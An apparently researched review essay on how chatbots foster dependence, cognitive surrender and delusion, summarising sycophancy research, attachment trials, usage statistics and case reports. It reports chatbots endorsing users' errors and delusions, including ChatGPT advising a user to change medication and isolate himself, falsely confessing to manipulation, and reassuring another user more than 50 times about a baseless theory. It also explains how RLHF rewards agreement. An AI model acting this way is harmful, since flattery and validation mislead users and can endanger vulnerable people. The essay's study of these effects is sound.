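Experiments support parts of the loop. Jones and colleagues varied an adviser's track record, and students who could see that it was reliable followed its advice more. The trials that later tested people without AI show that working with it can lower their performance. But nobody has shown that thinking less makes people trust AI more. Testing this would require a study that randomly varied access to AI and repeatedly measured trust, use and engagement over months.

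### Looking like an authority

People tend to assume that fluent language comes from a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that the tendency can persist even when users know they are dealing with a computer.

Newer chatbots may strengthen the impression by appearing to show their reasoning. Many models generate text known as a chain of thought before they answer, and users often see a summary of it or just a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues warn that although this text looks like a person working through a problem, it may not represent how the model reached its answer.

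They think people defer to a human-like adviser only if they also believe that it knows better than they do. We know that strangers have minds, for example, but we wouldn't ask most of them to work out a drug dose. In the strongest form of deference, the adviser's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction with an experiment on advice about personal conflicts. Warm, human-like wording didn't significantly change people's judgements. People trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but it didn't influence them more. Validation influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective. But the experiment didn't control who saw the adviser as objective, so people may have called an adviser objective because it had persuaded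 them.

Cheng's team didn't test visible reasoning. Lack and colleagues offer an argument without new data, though they cite a study in which even a random explanation raised trust in an AI. But models are often more accurate when they generate a chain of thought, and people who trust such models more may have learned this from experience. Researchers could test the effect of visible reasoning by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without it.

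### Why training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy differs from the other mechanisms because the mistake starts with the user. A common explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to score those replies higher.

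Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference can grow. In a common model of such comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(*βr*) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Here *β* represents how hard the developers push the chatbot towards high rewards.

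Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time before training, and raters prefer any agreeing reply to any correction 60 percent of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*β*. The chatbot then agrees 27 percent of the time with *β* = 1, and about 65 percent with *β* = 5. If raters had preferred corrections, the same training would have reduced agreement. Training also has almost nothing to amplify if the chatbot hardly ever agreed with the mistake before training.

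Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models usually favoured the corrections, but the agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

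Evidence is mixed on how strongly human raters favour replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching a user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although the reward model it studied also favoured truthful replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings and distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets, and the gap was often largest where the user was right.

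The preference for agreeable replies depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery, but Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows that even a weak preference can matter if training optimizes for it strongly enough.

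Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. In a small model trained with an automated judge, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge emphasised values such as empathy than when it played them down.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively sycophantic. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*).

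### What sycophancy does to ordinary users

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions 51 percent of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got an adviser that endorsed their actions, and others got one that disapproved. The table shows how much endorsement changed their ratings compared with disapproval.

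| Study | People | Setting | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined dispute, wording varied | +62% | −28% |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +43% | −21% |
| 3 | 800 | Own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. When the AI had disapproved of their actions, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent when it had endorsed them. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

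These effects are large for a single reply or a short chat, but the studies compared praise with criticism. They had no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much the praise raised people's certainty and how much the criticism lowered it. Some participants in the third study may also have been in the right.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13 percent more inclined to use the adviser again. The paper's title calls this dependence, but wanting to return after one session doesn't show that someone would find it hard to stop.

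Bo and colleagues asked 24 beginners in machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Every participant used two chatbots, a sycophantic one that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. Participants achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

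A similar share of the beginners' questions to each chatbot rested on misconceptions, and they relied on both to a similar extent, but the advice they got back differed. One participant received irrelevant code that confirmed a mistaken idea, spent several turns trying to make it run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The correcting chatbot also made people less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one did not.

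Only seven of the 24 participants noticed a difference related to agreement. Others blamed their own questions, and on average participants rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. This makes sycophancy hard for users to correct, because they may not realise they need to look for it.

The study was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the sycophantic chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot. Information from the answer key also helped the correcting chatbot identify misconceptions. An equally honest chatbot without that help might have missed some of them.

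### Are search engines and satnav any different?

People had similar worries about earlier tools, but the evidence for them is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported a "Google effect", in which people remembered facts less well if they expected a computer to save them. A large replication project in 2018 repeated a different experiment from the same paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, and did not find that they do. Later work found the memory effect only when people had reason to believe the computer would save the facts reliably. Lee and colleagues describe the evidence on "digital amnesia" as largely inconclusive.

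In a study published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used it more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. This is suggestive, but the follow-up was tiny and the drivers had chosen how much to use satellite navigation.

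People also missed out on practice with older tools. A satnav gives drivers a finished answer, so those who follow it may never learn the route. Chatbots can do the same for far more of a person's thinking, a difference of degree that may be very large. Lack and colleagues add that people learn how far to trust a simple machine by watching it succeed or fail. This is harder with a chatbot because its mistakes may go unnoticed.

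Sycophancy is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between AI and earlier tools, because a tool like a satnav doesn't praise its user's mistakes. Even so, people could already use search engines to look for pages that agreed with them. Bo and colleagues cite research in which people searching with a chatbot asked more confirmation-seeking questions than people using a search engine, and relied more on incorrect results.

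## How many users become dependent, and do they get there by degrees?

Nobody has measured how many people depend on AI in the sense of finding it hard to cut down or functioning worse without it. The nearest figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which searched their chat logs for warning signs and found serious ones in well under 1 percent of users or conversations. Studies lasting a few weeks to a year suggest that heavy users tend to remain heavy users, but they haven't shown ordinary use turning into dependence.

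### Warning signs in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed almost 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop reflecting what they care about, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

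Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they do after closing the chat, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user, from none to severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to raise the risk. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
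|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance on the AI in daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
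| Amplifying factor: treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Distorted actions come closest to cognitive surrender. Typically, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user seemed to send it unchanged. But the rates leave out most surrender at work or in study, because the first stage of the analysis filtered out purely technical conversations. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A programmer who accepts code without reading it would therefore not normally appear in the table.

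A small Anthropic model discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, leaving about 7 percent, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those that remained. The researchers checked the larger model's ratings against human ones for 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because there are only four levels and it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Some ratings were clearly mistaken. Among the conversations flagged for treating the AI as an authority, the second most common kind had the roles reversed, with users making Claude call them "Master".

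About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. The potential also rose with each amplifying factor. Some of that pattern may come from the method, because the same model rated everything from the same transcript and could score a dramatic conversation highly on several scales at once.

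Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and sometimes acted on it, and in 0.018 percent, the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some users in the second group had sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

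In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

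### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) counts users rather than conversations. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

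ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites. The estimate for emotional attachment, 0.15% of weekly users, therefore comes to about 1.2 million people a week. Platformer did the same calculation for psychosis and mania and got 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

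The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the attachment figure as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence", which it describes in terms of craving, submission and self-deception. OpenAI measured signs of emotional reliance, which is a broader category. In one of its example conversations, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, which could be a symptom of dependence or a passing remark after a bad day.

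Classifier errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. The share of users that a classifier flags is

share flagged = (true share × detection rate) + (share without signs × false-alarm rate).

Suppose that 200 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else would flag 160 real cases and about 500 false ones. The total of 660 users is about 0.07 percent, which matches OpenAI's published figure, but the true share in this example is only 0.02 percent and three quarters of the flagged users are false alarms. The published figure could also be too low. If a classifier had no false alarms but missed half the real cases, it would flag 0.07 percent of users when the true share was 0.14 percent.

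OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but the announcement gives no error rates. The Claude study has the same weakness. If Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged severe reliance in only half a percent of the conversations it rated, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 1 in 2,700, close to the reported 1 in 2,500. A check on 50 conversations can't detect an error rate that low.

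The two companies' figures aren't comparable either, because Anthropic's counts conversations and OpenAI's counts people. One very dependent person might account for dozens of Claude conversations in a week but would count once in OpenAI's estimate. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. With a stable set of users, 0.15 percent a week would be 0.15 percent over the year if the same people showed signs every week, but 7.8 percent if different people did each week.

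Many more people turn to a chatbot for emotional reasons than show these signs. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. But such use is a small share of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. In June 2025, Anthropic put emotional or therapeutic conversations at about 3 percent of Claude's total (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

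Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in the Claude study in isolation, so they can't tell whether users with severe signs had mild ones six months earlier. On almost every scale, more conversations show mild signs than severe ones. This might be because people move from one level to the next, but the same pattern would appear if they differed from the start and never changed.

### Depending on AI to think, and depending on it for comfort

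People can depend on AI cognitively or emotionally, and either can happen without the other. An analyst who can no longer plan a report without a chatbot may feel nothing for it, and someone who is distressed when a companion chatbot goes offline may reason perfectly well without it. Researchers don't always say which kind of dependence they mean. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* defines AI dependence as excessive reliance on AI for cognitive tasks, whereas the figures from OpenAI concern attachment.

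Hours of use do not measure either kind well. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* points out that frequent use may support learning, while people who need an AI's reassurance may be insecure about their own decisions. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their own behaviour did not match time-based measures of dependence.

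The two kinds sometimes occur together. In the Claude conversations with severe reliance, some users asked the AI what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about message limits or losing the conversation. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user appeared to have no working support from other people. Most users had some support, but with gaps that the AI filled.

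### Trials lasting about a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of communication mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and conversation type (any topic, a set personal topic or a set non-personal one). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

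People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. This held after the researchers accounted for each person's starting scores. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people who were already growing attached, or who were having a bad month, may have stayed longer. The starting scores don't rule this out, partly because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use. *PAUSE* describes the trial as finding "dose-dependent increases" in loneliness and dependence, which wrongly suggests that the researchers controlled the dose.

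Random assignment did affect how long people used the chatbot. Those given the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those given text averaged 4.4. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the voices drew people into longer conversations. A text user who spent six minutes a day was probably keener on the chatbot than a voice user who did, so comparing people with equal time undoes some of the randomisation.

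Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. The same team also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The New York Times reports that the people who used ChatGPT the most in this research had the worst outcomes on average, but it is just as unclear here whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes or the reverse.

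Unexpectedly, among heavy users, non-personal conversations were more strongly linked to emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that these users may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions and problem-solving, a form of cognitive dependence, but they didn't test how well participants could decide on their own. The questionnaire may also have mixed emotional and cognitive dependence, because it partly measured how much people needed the chatbot, and they could need it for practical reasons.

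A trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing cause and effect because it varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and showed an interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 UK adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy.

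The warm versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than the cold versions did. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical chatbots released in 2025 were fairly close to that level of warmth.

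Emotional conversations also raised reliance by 8.6 points, although people rated them 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones. The reliance score covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information, so it mixes emotional and cognitive reliance. Still, the result shows that talking to a chatbot about personal matters can make people more likely to turn to it for guidance.

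Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since people with an addiction may crave a thing they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25 percent for the warm version and 21 percent for the cold one.

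This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but calling the pattern a signal of dependency overstates the finding. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their wanting and liking had gone up or down, with no group for people who had barely changed. "Wanting" meant sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The classification did not require participants to have tried and failed to stop. The warm versions also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, good or bad.

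*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did include people who used no chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, or a large one confined to a few vulnerable people. But the result is a reason not to treat every new habit of chatting to an AI as an addiction.

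### A year with companion chatbots

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives at the first survey were using them more for companionship and confiding in them more at the second.

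Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is some of the best evidence that people move gradually from one kind of use to another. But it leaves out the 108 people who had stopped altogether, a quarter of those who returned. Using a chatbot for company also doesn't mean someone would struggle to give it up.

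In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse. The study's title says that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction, but the researchers measured all three at the same survey, so unhappiness or isolation could have come first. They adjusted for how people had felt a year earlier, but didn't test whether feeling worse led to heavier chatbot use later. Heavy users were also less likely to return for the second survey, and although the researchers corrected for this statistically, no correction can fully recover what happened to the people who left.

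### Does heavy use create dependence, or do vulnerable people use AI more?

Kirk's trial most strongly supports the view that use creates dependence, because the researchers assigned both the chatbot's manner and the topic. It shows that some kinds of use modestly increase attachment, but it does not show that more hours do. Kirk and colleagues also found that people were about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the AI after a month of conversations as after a single one. This comparison is weaker because they did not randomly assign people to the month or the single conversation.

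Some evidence also suggests that mental health problems come before dependence. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes a long-term study in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Desires for escape and social contact explained part of the link. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a study of adolescents that tested the same relationship and may be the same study. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, medical students who depended more on AI also reported more anxiety and depression, with correlations of about 0.3, but a single survey can't show which came first.

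Distress may lead people to use a chatbot, and heavy use may then add to the distress. Studies of smartphone addiction and depression have found influence in both directions, according to *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*. This is also the most plausible explanation for emotional dependence on chatbots, but no study has yet demonstrated the full cycle. Researchers have barely studied the question for cognitive dependence. The long-term studies relied on self-reports and did not test what people could do without AI.

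The most informative experiment would vary how much people use chatbots. Researchers could recruit heavy users and pay a random half of them to cut their use by, say, two thirds for two months. If heavy use creates dependence, those people should become less dependent than the rest and feel better. If dependence mostly reflects problems they already had, cutting down should change little, or might make them feel worse by removing a source of comfort. The experiment would also measure dependence directly, because some people would try to cut down and fail. Testing participants without AI before and after would show whether their cognitive skills recover.

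Following new users could show whether a rise in a person's use usually comes before or after a rise in their dependence. Researchers would need to measure loneliness, mental health and unassisted reasoning before people started using chatbots, then repeat the measurements every month or so, because two surveys a year apart are too few to show which rise came first.

AI companies already hold the data that could show whether people reach severe reliance by degrees. With users' consent, they could trace accounts back over months and count how many users with severe signs had earlier shown mild and then moderate ones. They would also need to count the users whose signs stayed mild, because earlier mild signs in severe cases would mean little if most people with mild signs never got worse.

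## What happened in the reported cases of delusion linked to chatbots?

In the best-documented cases, people started with an ordinary question or task. Over days or weeks of long conversations, they came to believe something extraordinary that the chatbot kept endorsing. The evidence comes from journalists who read transcripts, a few clinical reports, a support group's files and a study of 19 people's chat logs. Most of these people came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so their cases can't show how often this happens.

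### Eugene Torres and the false universe

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes the case of Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for everyday office tasks. The New York Times reported his case in June 2025, using a transcript he had supplied. That May, after a breakup, he asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Its replies soon described Torres as one of a few souls placed inside a false system to wake it from within.

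Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by detaching his mind from it. He asked ChatGPT how to do this and followed its advice to change his medication and drug use and to see as little of other people as he could. He still went to work, and used the chatbot there. At one point it told him that he would survive something deadly if he believed completely. Torres and his mother told the newspaper that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

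Torres eventually grew suspicious and told ChatGPT to stop flattering him and tell the truth. It replied that it had lied to him, had manipulated other people too and was now reforming. He believed this and followed its suggestion to alert OpenAI and the press. When the article appeared, he was still talking to ChatGPT, convinced that it was sentient and that he had to protect its new morality.

His doubts led him to a different false belief. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and a confession fits well after an accusation, so the confession isn't evidence that the chatbot had a plan.

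### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. The New York Times reconstructed the conversation that August. It began when he asked for a simple explanation of pi after watching a video about it with his son. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to describe a four-dimensional world in two dimensions, and ChatGPT called this insightful. He and ChatGPT then developed the idea into a supposed new theory of numbers that change over time.

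ChatGPT then wrote that the theory could break the encryption protecting online payments and communications, and that Brooks should warn the authorities. He contacted government agencies and security experts, but hardly anyone answered. Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't check the mathematics, but he kept asking whether the ideas were real or whether he sounded delusional. The newspaper counted more than 50 times that he asked, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

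Brooks got out of the delusion by describing the theory to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. When the newspaper had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue from points in Brooks's transcript, both responded much as ChatGPT had, so his case doesn't show that Gemini was the safer product. Gemini may have helped him because their conversation didn't include the earlier three weeks of agreement.

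Both men suspected that the chatbots were flattering them but carried on, so their cases don't fit neatly with the idea of cognitive surrender. Brooks scrutinised the theory constantly, but for weeks he relied on the chatbot that had helped to invent it. If delusion is on the same continuum as everyday reliance, people can reach it while still asking questions.

### How other people describe it

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral linked to a chatbot. Many had started with practical tasks, such as office or creative work, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. They often worked with the chatbot on something complex, such as a technical project or a sweeping theory, while it offered strong validation. Several came to believe that the chatbot was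 alive or conscious, and some became romantically attached to it without intending to.

Some of the nine also acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or trying to patent an invention. They described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Nine people's memories of a crisis can't establish its typical course, especially as these people may have learned from news reports what a spiral is supposed to look like. But the move from practical to personal tasks also appears in transcripts, which don't depend on memory.

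The beliefs in reported cases tend to share a few themes. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) identify three: a spiritual awakening or mission, a sentient or godlike AI, and an AI that returns the user's romantic love. Brooks, who now helps run a support group, gave The Hustle a slightly different list in *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. He sees delusions about mathematics and science; spiritual delusions, which he finds harder to disprove; and persecutory delusions, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict.

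Au Yeung and colleagues also note that cases rarely involve hallucinations or the disordered speech seen in other psychotic illness. This is why some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that their account of the patterns is a narrative summary of press and case reports, and that some patterns reflect their own clinical judgement.

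### Where the cases come from

Many of the cases were collected by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that Etienne Brisson founded in 2025. Futurism's *Reality Check* reports that he started it after someone close to him had a delusional spiral with ChatGPT that ended in a court-ordered hospital stay. An earlier Futurism article reported more than 50 submissions to the project's online form. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* reports that the project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025.

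Later figures are for membership of the project's support group, which includes friends and relatives, so they can't be read as numbers of cases. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the group had around 200 members, and an undated article in The Hustle gives about 400.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful analysis of the project's files. The project received 237 responses to its survey between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 reports from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements.

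They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports. The table shows what those 102 reports described. A report could appear in more than one row.

| Feature | Reports | Share of the 102 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission or talent | 58 | 57 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 50 | 49 |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 47 | 46 |
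| Persecutory beliefs | 35 | 34 |
| Religious beliefs | 18 | 18 |
| Scientific or pseudoscientific discovery | 16 | 16 |

Of the 185 reports, 57 percent mentioned social isolation, 33 percent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 percent the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Eight mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, but the other 147 didn't make the outcome clear, so the figures don't show that recovery is rare. The 49 percent figure for validation is limited in the same way, because someone writing a short account could leave out how the chatbot behaved.

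It was also hard to tell from a short account whether someone had been deluded. The pairs of raters agreed on this in only 71 percent of reports before the third rater stepped in. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive, which may have made that belief more prominent.

The project has said that more than 60 percent of its members had no history of mental illness. Morrin and colleagues' overall figure seems consistent with this, since only 32 percent of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but it is probably too low because the form for relatives didn't ask about past diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 55 percent reported a diagnosis, compared with 9 percent of the reports by others. Few people in either group reported an earlier psychotic disorder (6 percent overall), and the 55 percent includes people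 whose harm involved no delusion.

Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a review of 71 news articles about 36 cases. The articles concentrated on suicide and hospital admission, and often blamed the chatbot with limited evidence. People who briefly believed a chatbot's theory and then dismissed it are unlikely to appear in news reports or a support group's files.

The sources also overlap. Brisson is a co-author of Morrin's study. Brooks is the subject of a famous press account, a moderator of the support group and the project's first employee. Both men helped connect researchers with participants for the chat-log study described below. The number of publications therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is, and adding up their cases would count some people more than once.

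### What doctors have reported

Clinical reports depend less on people coming forward to describe an AI harm, and doctors can check for other causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her, "You're not crazy."

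She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. The delusions resolved after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication. She became psychotic again three months later, after stopping the antipsychotic and restarting the stimulant while still using chatbots heavily. Because these factors overlapped, the relapse can't show which of them mattered.

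*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports a case with fewer competing explanations. Søren Dinesen Østergaard is the Danish psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease. He had started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters.

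Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff later gave him sedatives against his will. The delusions faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

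Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case shows that a first episode can occur without any known vulnerability. But bipolar disorder often appears in a person's twenties, and early mania can make people talk and write for hours, so the illness may have caused some of the chatbot use.

Sidse Godske Olsen, Østergaard and a colleague searched the Danish psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences. Worsened delusions were the most prominent harm, but the 38 also included patients with other problems, such as eating disorders. The final version of the study appeared in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in 2026.

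Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07 percent, but this is not a rate of harm among chatbot users, because the records cover people already in psychiatric care, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. Staff also had no general duty to ask about chatbots, so they would have missed some cases. A note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT made the delusions worse.

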